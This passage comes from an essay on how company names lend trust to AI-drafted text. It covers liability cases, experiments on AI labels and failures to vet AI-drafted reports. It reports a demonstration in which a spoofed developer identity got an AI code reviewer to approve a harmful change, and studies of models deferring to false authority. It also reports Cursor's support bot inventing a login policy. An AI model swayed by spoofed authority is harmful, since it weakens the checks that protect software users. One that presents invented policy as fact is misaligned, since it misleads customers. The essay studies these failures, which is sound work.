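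Flanagan (2026) suggests in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents is to help settle who is liable when something goes wrong. She also sees a risk to privacy. If services could link an agent's activities to one another and to its user, they might learn that the user has an illness or is looking for a new job. An outsider with a complaint against a company may not need such detailed records, because the law can hold the company responsible whichever agent or employee was involved.

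### Apparent authority

In law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, the *principal*. An agent can bind the principal through *actual authority*, which the principal has given, or through *apparent authority*, which exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

Suppose Tarn puts a salesman behind its trade counter and privately tells him never to give more than 5% off, but he promises a customer 10%. Tarn would normally have to honour the promise, because it put him at the counter and the customer had no way of knowing about the limit. If she had known about the limit, she couldn't hold Tarn to the promise. She also couldn't do so if a stranger had walked in and introduced himself as Tarn's salesman, since Tarn did nothing to support his claim.

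Apparent authority resembles inherited authority in that an outsider relies on something the organisation did, such as connecting an agent to a mailbox. But apparent authority determines whether the company is bound, which doesn't depend on vetting, so a promise can bind Tarn even if three managers read it first.

The doctrine is awkward to apply to software, because an AI system isn't a legal person and so can't be a legal agent. A court can avoid this problem by treating the software's output as the company's own statements.

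### Air Canada's chatbot

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took that route in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied within the 90 days. The airline refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

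Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer through the link. Rivers rejected this because customers had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another.

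The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that reasonable reliance on the information had caused a loss. Rivers found all of this proved and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (Two of the sums in his decision are C$10 out. By his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

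Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been an agent in the technical sense. But the ruling supports the idea that readers can reasonably rely on an answer given in a company's name, even when it comes from a machine. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer.

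The case is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it was "not a court decision", and the law academic Steve Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the analysis rather superficial. Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might do better.

Warnings may also help a company avoid liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer about him. It found that the journalist who received the answer could not reasonably have taken it as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Defamation has different rules from negligent misrepresentation, but both cases depended partly on how a reasonable reader would treat a machine's answer. According to Otsuka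 and colleagues, no jurisdiction had a liability framework made for autonomous agents as of April 2026, so courts have to adapt older law.

### A support email from "Sam"

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", a bot, citing a new login policy that did not exist. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the email described the logouts as "expected behavior" under this policy. eWeek quotes the email as calling "one device per subscription" a "core security feature".

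The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of the company that makes Cursor, apologised on Reddit for the bot's "incorrect response" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

This is a clear case of inherited authority. Customers acted on the email because it came from Cursor's support desk, and anyone there who knew the login rules would have stopped it. Moffatt at least knew that the answer came from a chatbot, whereas Cursor's customers saw a human first name. Checking the sender's domain would not have helped them, because the email did come from Cursor's support desk.

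### Does liability give readers a reason to trust?

A company has a reason to prevent its agent's mistakes and is usually better placed than its customers to do so. Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answers against its own policy once, so that passengers didn't each have to. Negligence also depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so vetting can protect the company as well as the reader.

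But the strength of the incentive depends on how many harmed readers claim. The invented organisation's rate of serious errors is 2% with vetting and 15% without. If each error again costs a reader $1,000, vetting saves readers an average of $130 per output. If vetting costs the organisation $50 per output, it should vet when every harmed reader claims and wins, because it avoids an average of $130 in compensation. If only one in five does, it avoids $26 and is better off not vetting. Vetting breaks even when about 38% of harmed readers (50/130) claim and win.

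Under a negligence rule, the break-even point falls to a third, because an organisation that vets properly doesn't have to pay for the 2% of errors that remain, so readers bear those losses.

Moffatt's experience suggests that few customers would pursue a claim to the end. An Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", yet Moffatt had to go to a tribunal and wait another year to get C$812.02. Bad publicity can partly make up for the lack of claims, as Cursor's cancellations show, but those customers could see the fault and had a forum where they could compare experiences.

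A company's liability is a better reason to trust a fare quotation than a statistic in a free report, because the loss from a wrong fare is easier to prove. It is a poor reason for trust where a mistake could injure somebody, since compensation doesn't undo an injury. Readers also can't use liability to work out which of a company's outputs somebody has checked. Air Canada was as responsible for its correct web page as for its chatbot's wrong answer, so its liability could not have helped Moffatt decide which to believe.

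## Reliance: how readers respond to a name and to an AI label

Jake Moffatt believed a chatbot's answer about fares partly because he found it on Air Canada's website. Researchers can measure how much a name adds to a text's credibility by giving people the same text under different names. They can test the effect of an AI label by showing it to some readers and not others.

### The same text under different names

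*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes a classic experiment in which students read articles on four topics, and only the source named on each article differed between groups. For example, some students saw a piece on antihistamines attributed to a medical journal, and others saw it attributed to a mass-market picture magazine. The percentage of students who moved towards an article's view, minus the percentage who moved away, averaged 23% for credible sources and 6.6% for less credible ones.

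The effect varied by topic. For antihistamines, the figures were 22.6% for the credible source and 13.3% for the less credible one, but for an article on the future of cinemas the less credible source was slightly more persuasive. Four weeks later, the credible sources had lost their overall advantage. Hovland and Weiss thought people remembered the arguments but had stopped connecting them with their sources. If so, someone may keep using an unvetted figure long after forgetting which organisation issued it, and then has no reason to look for a correction.

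These were students' opinions on public questions, and some of the sources were individuals, so the percentages don't apply to a manufacturer's temperature limits.

### Trust in people who disclose AI use

Most recent experiments vary the AI label instead of the name. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 of them, with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The tasks ranged from communications to art, and the people disclosing AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that participants placed less trust in people who disclosed using AI. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust.

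Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026), examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In an experiment with written scenarios, disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical. This made the person seem less committed and, in turn, less authentic, which lowered trust. The researchers left competence out of this chain because disclosure can suggest either that a worker is better equipped or that they rely too heavily on the tool.

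So the participants were mostly judging the person, and none of the three perceptions concerns errors in the work. A reader may think less of a colleague for using AI and still copy her figures into a budget.

### An AI label under the CDC's name

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the main public health agency in the United States. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 American adults four health posts under its name, on subjects such as melanoma and strep throat. Participants fell into five groups:

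- One group saw no mention of AI.
- One saw a statement that the CDC had not used AI.
- One saw "This message was edited by AI".
- One saw "This message was generated by AI".
- One learned that AI had generated the posts only after reading all four.

Labelling the posts from the start made them less credible, and readers retained 17% less of the information. Late disclosure did more damage to trust in the CDC. The paper is inconsistent about whether an early label also hurt the agency. The abstract says the CDC kept its credibility, but the introduction reports a fall in both its perceived trustworthiness and its perceived expertise. People who saw no notice did not suspect AI.

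The labels were false as far as the researchers knew. They had taken the posts from the CDC's Instagram account because they wanted material that the agency already considered good enough to publish. Readers therefore discounted sound medical advice over a label that had nothing to do with its quality. A label that lowers reliance on both checked and unchecked text is a crude way to stop readers from trusting unvetted text because it carries an organisation's name.

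### AI labels on news

Results for news are mixed. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, found that crediting AI in the byline, alone or with a human, made no significant difference to credibility, but revealing concealed AI use afterwards reduced it. In a study of 207 people by Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025), participants considered AI a less credible news source on any topic. The AI label made them less willing to share political news but not other news. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label on an article about universal basic income lowered its perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

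The wording of the label may explain some of the disagreement. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found "AI-generated" messages less credible than "AI-assisted" ones. Long and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi's earlier finding that most readers took an AI label to mean complete automation. The loss of trust disappeared when readers learned that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. This result conflicts with Schilke and Reimann's finding that wording made no difference, though Altay and Gilardi measured trust in content, while Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person.

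An AI label can also increase readers' trust. The Debrief describes a study in which people judged false AI-generated claims to be more factual when the claims were labelled as such, apparently because they expected a machine to be objective.

Readers may not register a label. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly changed on average, and participants were poor at recalling the picture's source.

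*Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) compared news articles with no AI notice, a one-line notice and a detailed one. The detailed notice listed the steps that involved AI, confirmed that human editors had overseen the work and gave a contact for reporting errors. It lowered trust and subscriptions, while the one-line notice barely changed either. The drop in trust is odd, because the confirmation of human oversight should have reassured people. Participants checked the article's sources least often when there was no notice, so disclosure may prompt some of the checking that a name discourages, even if it loses the publisher subscribers.

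None of these experiments varied the organisation's name and the AI label together, so they can't show whether a label offsets a name. A direct test needs four groups of readers, who see the same text from a well-known or an unknown organisation, with or without a label. If R is how far readers rely on the text, then

reduction in the name's effect = (R known, no label − R unknown, no label) − (R known, label − R unknown, label)

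Suppose that, without an AI label, 80% of readers act on a text from a known organisation and 50% act on one from an unknown organisation. If the label lowers these figures to 70% and 40%, readers are more cautious about both, but the known name still adds 30 points, so the label has not reduced the name's effect. If the label lowers them to 50% and 45%, the name adds only 5 points, so the label has reduced its effect by 25 points. Long and colleagues' experiment includes only the two groups with the known name, so it cannot measure this reduction.

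### What developers say and what they do

Code reviewers have more reason than most readers to look past a name, because checking is their job. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests by humans and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI ones less, and 61% said they required more evidence for them. If doubts remained at the end, 43.9% would block an AI pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one. For AI pull requests, they gave less weight to the author's track record and more to the expertise of the person who had instructed the AI.

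These are self-reports, and experiments give less clear results. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision with a human or an AI label. The label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with 28 students, those who knew that a language model had written some code inspected it differently and did better on some measures of checking and repair.

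Tang's students had to repair the code, while Singh's developers only had to accept or reject it. A label may help more when someone already has to work through the code in detail.

### A borrowed name and an AI reviewer

Many software projects now use AI to review pull requests, and these reviewers often see names and descriptions along with the code. In April 2026, researchers at the company Manifold Security showed the risk by putting a trusted developer's name and email address on a harmful change, which a reviewer based on Claude approved. SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity*, which summarises a report in The Register, adds that the test workflow was set to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends".

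The reviewer had been given a rule to accept a name as a reason for approval, so the approval was partly the result of a bad rule. The demonstration shows that such an approval can happen, but not how often.

The name was easy to borrow because Git accepts whatever author name its user types in. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, a paper by Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues for the 2025 NDSS security conference, analysed some 26 million commits in more than 50,000 widely used GitHub projects. It concluded that attackers could abuse the contribution process in 85.9% of the projects.

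GitHub links commits to accounts by email address, which creates a weakness when addresses are old. Holtgrave and colleagues found 573,043 addresses in these projects that an outsider could claim. Anyone who claimed one would acquire a history of contributions to important software without writing any of it. Signed commits offer some protection, but 95.4% of contributors had never signed one, and only 0.2% of projects had signatures on every commit. These figures measure opportunities for deception, and there could be far fewer actual attacks.

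### Measuring the effect of a name on AI models

An AI reviewer may give weight to a name even when no rule requires it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 pieces of code with a security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. One version of the prompt attributed each piece to a principal security engineer who had worked on Google's well-known Project Zero team, and the other attributed the same code to a newly hired junior developer.

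The table shows what changed when the junior developer's description replaced the expert's, in percentage points.

| Model | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +25.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +23.5 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +17.6 | +18.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +16.1 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
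| GPT 5.2 | −4.4 | −5.8 |

The first five models found many more flaws in the supposed junior's code, but they also raised about as many extra false alarms. The description changed how readily they flagged code but did not improve their ability to tell bad code from good. Comparison with a neutral prompt suggests that crediting the expert had a larger effect than crediting the junior. Mistral's detection rate was 17.5 points lower than with the neutral prompt when the prompt credited the expert, and only 6 points higher when it credited the junior.

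The three commercial models at the bottom of the table look much better, though a small average difference can hide changes in both directions. Claude missed 12 flaws under the expert's name that it caught under the junior's, and caught 15 under the expert's name that it missed under the junior's. GPT found more flaws than usual when the prompt mentioned the expert. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the expert's security credentials led it to analyse the code more carefully. Newer models may behave differently.

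Models can also give up a correct answer when a source contradicts it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, put trivia questions to eight models, then added a sentence saying that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, this overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. The researchers also varied the wording for the five models whose internal workings they could inspect, and found that hedged wording had the least effect.

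A language model represents a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. Kumar and Chopra averaged these lists for prompts with and without the false source and used the difference to define a direction, v, with a length of 1. They could then remove that direction from the model's internal state, h:

new h = h − (h · v)v

The product h · v measures how much of h lies along v. In an example with two numbers instead of thousands, h is (5, 10) and v is (0.6, 0.8), so h · v is 3 + 8 = 11. Subtracting 11v, which is (6.6, 8.8), from h leaves (−1.6, 1.2). Nothing along v remains, because −1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.

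In the model Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with the false source by about 70 percentage points. Removing a similar direction, based on claims by a user who claimed to be an expert, cut it by only 11 points. Training a model to stop agreeing with its users may therefore leave it almost as likely to accept a false claim from a supposed authority.

Some of these changes would be reasonable if the source were real, since it is often sensible to believe a verified source over one's own memory. The note also named no organisation. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable* (2026) used real names, and found that adding an affiliation such as Google DeepMind or MIT cut the accuracy of AI recommenders by up to 32.5%. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) found that models deferred more to endorsers with a higher stated rank, and that titles such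 as "Chief Medical Officer" were among the most effective. By contrast, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The study had four models rate 4,800 statements under ten conditions, including one with no source.

This matters for organisations that use one AI system to check another's work. If Tarn Valves had a model review its agent's memo and attributed the memo to the chief engineer in the prompt, the model might approve it because of her name. Customers would then trust her name because they assumed the memo had been checked, even though the check had relied on her name too. A simple precaution is to remove names and titles before review, at least where the reviewer doesn't need them.

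### Disclosure rules in Europe and California

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. This duty does not apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving the makers of existing systems more time to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks, but it left the date for published text unchanged.

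The exemption makes sense if a label is meant to warn readers that nobody has taken responsibility for a text. The warning is unnecessary once an editor has reviewed the text and a publisher will answer for it. But readers can't see the review, so in practice they have the publisher's name in place of a label. The article also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher might claim the exemption after a quick read that fell well short of vetting. The first draft of the Commission's code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, called for publishers who use the exemption to document the review, though such records would help regulators more than readers.

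Much of what agents produce is outside this rule. A commit is not usually published to inform the public, and Tarn's memo to its own customers probably isn't either. Another part of Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. That would cover a support bot like Cursor's "Sam" if it served customers in the EU.

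California requires both a label and a review for police reports. Under Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, an officer who writes a report wholly or partly with AI must state this in the report and identify the program. The officer must also endorse the report by signing to confirm that he or she has reviewed it and that its facts are true. An officer could still sign without reading, but police agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report. A defence lawyer who obtained both could see what the officer had changed. If the officer changed nothing, the draft may have needed no changes, but the lawyer could fairly ask how closely the officer had read it.

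### Do labels punish honesty?

Schilke and Reimann's results support a common complaint about labels, that someone who admits to using AI loses trust while a colleague who hides it loses none unless she is found out. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* adds that exposure probably reduces trust more than disclosure does. If exposure reduces trust twice as much, hiding AI use loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Long and colleagues' participants did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, so the chance of exposure may often be small.

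A loss of trust is unfair only if the trust was deserved. Readers are better off if a label makes them rely less on an unvetted report, or if a notice prompts them to check the sources. But an AI label also lowers trust in work that somebody has checked properly.

The invented organisation with 1,000 outputs a year shows what this costs. It vets 600 of them, which have an error rate of 2%, and leaves 400 unvetted, which have an error rate of 15%. Checking an output costs a reader $50, and acting on an error costs $1,000. Suppose agents drafted all 400 unvetted outputs and 300 of the vetted ones, 700 in total.

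| What carries a label | What the reader should check | Total cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 1,000 | $50,000 |
| All 700 AI drafts | The 700 with labels | $41,000 |
| Only the 400 unvetted drafts | The 400 with labels | $32,000 |
| The AI drafts, except half of the unvetted ones | All 1,000 | $50,000 |

An honest label on every AI draft saves the reader $9,000, but she still spends $15,000 checking 300 drafts that somebody has already vetted. The complaint about honesty should make us worry about the last row. If 200 of the unvetted drafts go out without a label, the labelled and unlabelled groups both contain 500 outputs and 36 errors. The reader then can't use the label to judge which outputs are more likely to contain errors, even though every label is true.

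The third row is close to what Article 50 would achieve if every publisher obeyed it and every review were real. It also reduces the penalty for honesty, because a publisher can avoid the label by doing the review. But a missing label looks the same whether an editor reviewed the text or the publisher ignored the rule. A signed statement like California's is harder to confuse with neglect, because someone has to add it. Anyone who signs for a report without reading it has also made a false statement under their own name.

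## Vetting: how unchecked reports were issued as official ones

Europe's exemption for reviewed text and California's signed police reports both depend on somebody having read the draft properly. Reading can mean anything from a glance to a week's work. A check counts as vetting only if it meets five conditions:

1. A named person is responsible for it.
2. That person knows the subject well enough to recognise an error.
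3. She can consult the sources, such as test records, cited works or raw data.
4. She can stop the release.
5. She has enough time for the length and difficulty of the text.

At Tarn Valves, a new sales assistant could not have vetted the memo, because he wouldn't have understood the test records. An engineer without the records couldn't have vetted it either, because plenty of seals withstand 80 °C and the figure would have looked fine to her. And if the memo had to go out at nine o'clock whatever she found, she could only have proofread it.

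Naming the person responsible for checking a report makes the check harder to skip. When nobody in particular is responsible, each person can assume that a colleague has done it. The name also gives a doubtful reader somebody to ask, though it doesn't make the checker any better at finding errors.

The time a check needs is easy to underestimate. Suppose a report has 120 citations and each takes four minutes to look up, so that checking them all takes eight hours. A reviewer with one hour can look up 15, or an eighth of them. If she picks a share s of the citations at random and k of the 120 are false, her chance of finding at least one false citation is roughly

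1 − (1 − s)^k

With five false citations, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.875^5, or about 49%. To raise it to 95%, she would have to look up 54 citations, which would take more than three and a half hours. If only one citation is false, her chance of finding it equals the share she checks, one in eight. Sampling therefore works well for catching a careless document but poorly for catching a single wrong figure like the one in Tarn's memo. If an agent drafts ten such reports overnight, looking up all their citations would take 80 hours.

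In most of the well-documented failures, people drafted documents with AI and then issued them themselves, whereas an agent released the forum post at Meta on its own. These cases show how checks get missed even in organisations with competent staff and written procedures, though not how often an agent would send out a bad report. In each case, somebody had to copy, approve or file the text, so they had at least one chance to notice a mistake. When an agent has its own access to a mailbox or website, nobody gets that chance unless the organisation adds a check.

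### A football match that never took place

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council advised Aston Villa to give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on 6 November. Such groups bring together the police, the council and others to advise on safety at large events. This one relied heavily on West Midlands Police, who cited violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

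The decision caused a national row, and the home secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the evidence behind it. The chief inspector, Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter of 14 January, compared what the force had told the group on four occasions:

| Date in 2025 | What the police provided | What Cooke found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Oral briefing | The commander's briefing was not materially inaccurate |
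| 10 October | Letter | Some inaccurate and unbalanced statements about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | Oral briefing, at the meeting that advised the ban | It did not repeat the letter's errors |
| 24 October | Written report | It repeated the letter's errors and added more |

The written report referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in November 2023 that never happened. One interviewee told the inspectors that the claim came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool that the force had used for a search, and called it "an AI hallucination". The claim was one of the easiest in the report to check, since anyone can look up a football fixture.

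The false match can't explain the advice of 16 October, because the group received it eight days later. It could still have done harm, because the ban stayed in place and the chair intended to use the report when reconsidering it.

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and traced only the West Ham match to AI. Some of the others look like ordinary confusion or exaggeration. For example, the report claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. The Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had gone into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed. The Dutch commanders said the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris.

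Nobody could settle exactly what the Dutch had told the force, because the two sides had spoken by video on 1 October without recording the call, and the British officer had thrown away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Without the notes, a reviewer could not have checked the report against them, though they would have had the time and knowledge to do so.

The force had people whose job was to test such material. But the "bronze" commander for intelligence, the officer running that part of the operation, was not involved in preparing the report, and some of its contents had never passed through the force's intelligence structure. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. The most senior level of the force appears to have approved the report, but a senior officer who doesn't go back to the sources can only judge whether a claim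 sounds right.

The group's chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". An officer told the inspectors that the force also based its main media messages on the report. The report's mistakes therefore spread to public statements, whose readers were even less able to trace them.

### What the later inquiries added

The count of one AI error in eight is uncertain. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Some of this material was already in the letter of 10 October, so it reached the group before the advice of 16 October. The committee did not specify which claims came from Copilot, so it is impossible to say how many of Cooke's eight should count as AI errors.

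No one has established how much the AI material influenced the ban. The briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors, though Cooke thought the commanders must have had them in mind when they recommended keeping the fans away. The force also had real intelligence about tension in Birmingham, including calls for local people to arm themselves. Both Cooke and the committee put much of the blame on confirmation bias. The force already considered Maccabi fans dangerous, so it did little to question false claims about them.

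The Home Affairs Committee also had trouble finding out where the West Ham match had come from. On 1 December, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told it the source was "social media scraping", not AI. On 6 January, he said the force did not use AI and that a Google search had produced the error. Six days later, he wrote to correct this and apologised. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January, although others in the force knew by then.

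Anyone who believed Guildford's earlier assurance did so because a chief constable had told Parliament that his force had "got to the bottom of" the matter, but he was repeating advice he had not tested. An unchecked claim can gain authority in this way without AI. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reports that Guildford retired early after the home secretary said she had no confidence in him.

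A conduct investigation into Guildford, three officers and a member of staff is continuing, according to a 26 August update from the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026). The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to ensure the written report was properly scrutinised. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow. Its update also says the 24 October report "underpinned the decision to ban" the fans, which is hard to reconcile with advice the group had given eight days earlier.

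Cooke's findings may change too. He called them preliminary, and in June the force's head of internal audit still referred to Cooke's letter as interim (Joyce, 2026, *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*).

### Two court rulings that skipped review

On 23 July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation.

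CorMedix's lawyers wrote to Neals about mistakes in his opinion. A letter from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists their complaints. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making. It also quoted words that did not appear in the earlier decisions it cited, and said judges had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misstated the outcomes or holdings of three cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the errors in the two rulings included misquoted state law and references to people who did not appear in the case.

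Each judge explained what happened in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the CorMedix opinion without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had banned such use, but only verbally at the time. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft from public documents in the case.

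Both judges said that rulings normally go through several rounds of review, in which software checks the citations and clerks check the software. Both said that the published ruling was an early draft that had not gone through this review. Neither explained how a draft was posted as the final version.

The judges' accounts are also their defence, but if they are accurate, these offices had named reviewers with legal training, legal databases and full power to reject a draft. But release didn't depend on review, so staff could post a ruling that no one had reviewed. Software can enforce that link more reliably than a busy office can. The harness around an agent can block a document from being sent until a particular person has released it, though that person may still not read it.

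Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft before he sees it. Staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule should catch invented cases almost automatically, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. It is less likely to catch a real case whose outcome is misstated, as in the CorMedix opinion, because somebody has to read the printout to notice the error.

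Lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had reportedly cited the CorMedix opinion before Neals withdrew it. If so, the opinion is a clear example of inherited authority, because lawyers cite a ruling as a judge's decision, and Neals had not reviewed this one. One reason Neals gave for removing the opinion from public view was that he did not want anyone to rely on it in future cases.

Some of the correspondence about these errors also contains errors. A footnote in the letter from Senator Chuck Grassley's office names Wingate, instead of Neals, as the judge in the CorMedix case. The letter also complains that Neals's replacement opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one, but Neals quoted a footnote from the replacement that did. Wingate gave his own case number with two different years. These mistakes appear in letters that people had every reason to check carefully, so an error alone doesn't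 prove that a document wasn't vetted.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Clients pay a consultancy partly for its care, so they have good reason to expect it to check its reports thoroughly. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published Deloitte's review of the system the department used to penalise jobseekers who failed to meet their obligations. Deloitte's fee was about A$440,000.

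Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, some attributed to real scholars. The review also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which added a disclosure that the work had involved GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, running on the department's cloud account. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

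Deloitte and the department said that the corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations. Rudge was unconvinced, because the new version often replaced a single false reference with several real ones. He thought this suggested that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

His objection is about what a reviewer has to check. Replacing a false reference with a real one repairs the footnote, but the claim it is attached to may be no better supported than before. To vet the claim, a reviewer has to read the new source and be willing to delete the claim if the source doesn't support it. The report's recommendations could still be sound, because a report may rest on interviews and technical tests as well as literature, but the reader can't tell whether they are from a corrected list of references.

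It is unclear from outside which condition Deloitte failed to meet. Perhaps nobody was responsible for the references, or somebody was and ran out of time. The references could be verified, since court judgments are public and a library catalogue shows whether a book exists, but two organisations put their names to the report before an outsider checked them.

### Seven footnotes in a US health policy

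In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued new funding notices for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program. The notices required every grantee to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as an understanding of how a healthy body functions. HHS added seven footnotes to support the idea.

Several counties and organisations sued, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the footnotes. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets out her results. Two of the cited articles did not exist. Three more footnotes named real authors but the wrong journals, and the similar articles those authors had published elsewhere did not support HHS's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS had cited it on adolescent decision-making. Talmor did not challenge the remaining two footnotes.

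Judge Christopher Cooper quoted her findings in *Hennepin County v. HHS* on 19 August and wrote that citations like these were "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This kind of error makes that a reasonable inference, but it doesn't prove that anyone used AI. Crosscheck slightly overstates the problem when it calls five of the footnotes "not real", because its own table lists only two articles as invented.

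Looking up any three of the seven footnotes would have exposed the problem, even if the two unchallenged ones were sound. A reviewer who looked up only two at random would have missed every faulty footnote only by picking exactly those two, a chance of 2/7 × 1/6, or about 5%. Either check would have taken minutes, so lack of time is a poor excuse.

The footnotes also mattered because, by law, three quarters of the programme's money goes to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and HHS admitted in its own notice that there was a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. Cooper accepted that HHS could choose its own policy on teenage pregnancy, but not that it could impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grants.

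West Midlands Police were in a similar position when they wrote their report. The advisory group had already recommended the ban, and its chair then wanted the reasons in writing. A language model will readily produce support for a conclusion someone has already reached, and colleagues who share that conclusion have little reason to test it. A reviewer from outside the team, or one with no stake in the decision, is more likely to check the footnotes.

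### Do better models make vetting unnecessary?

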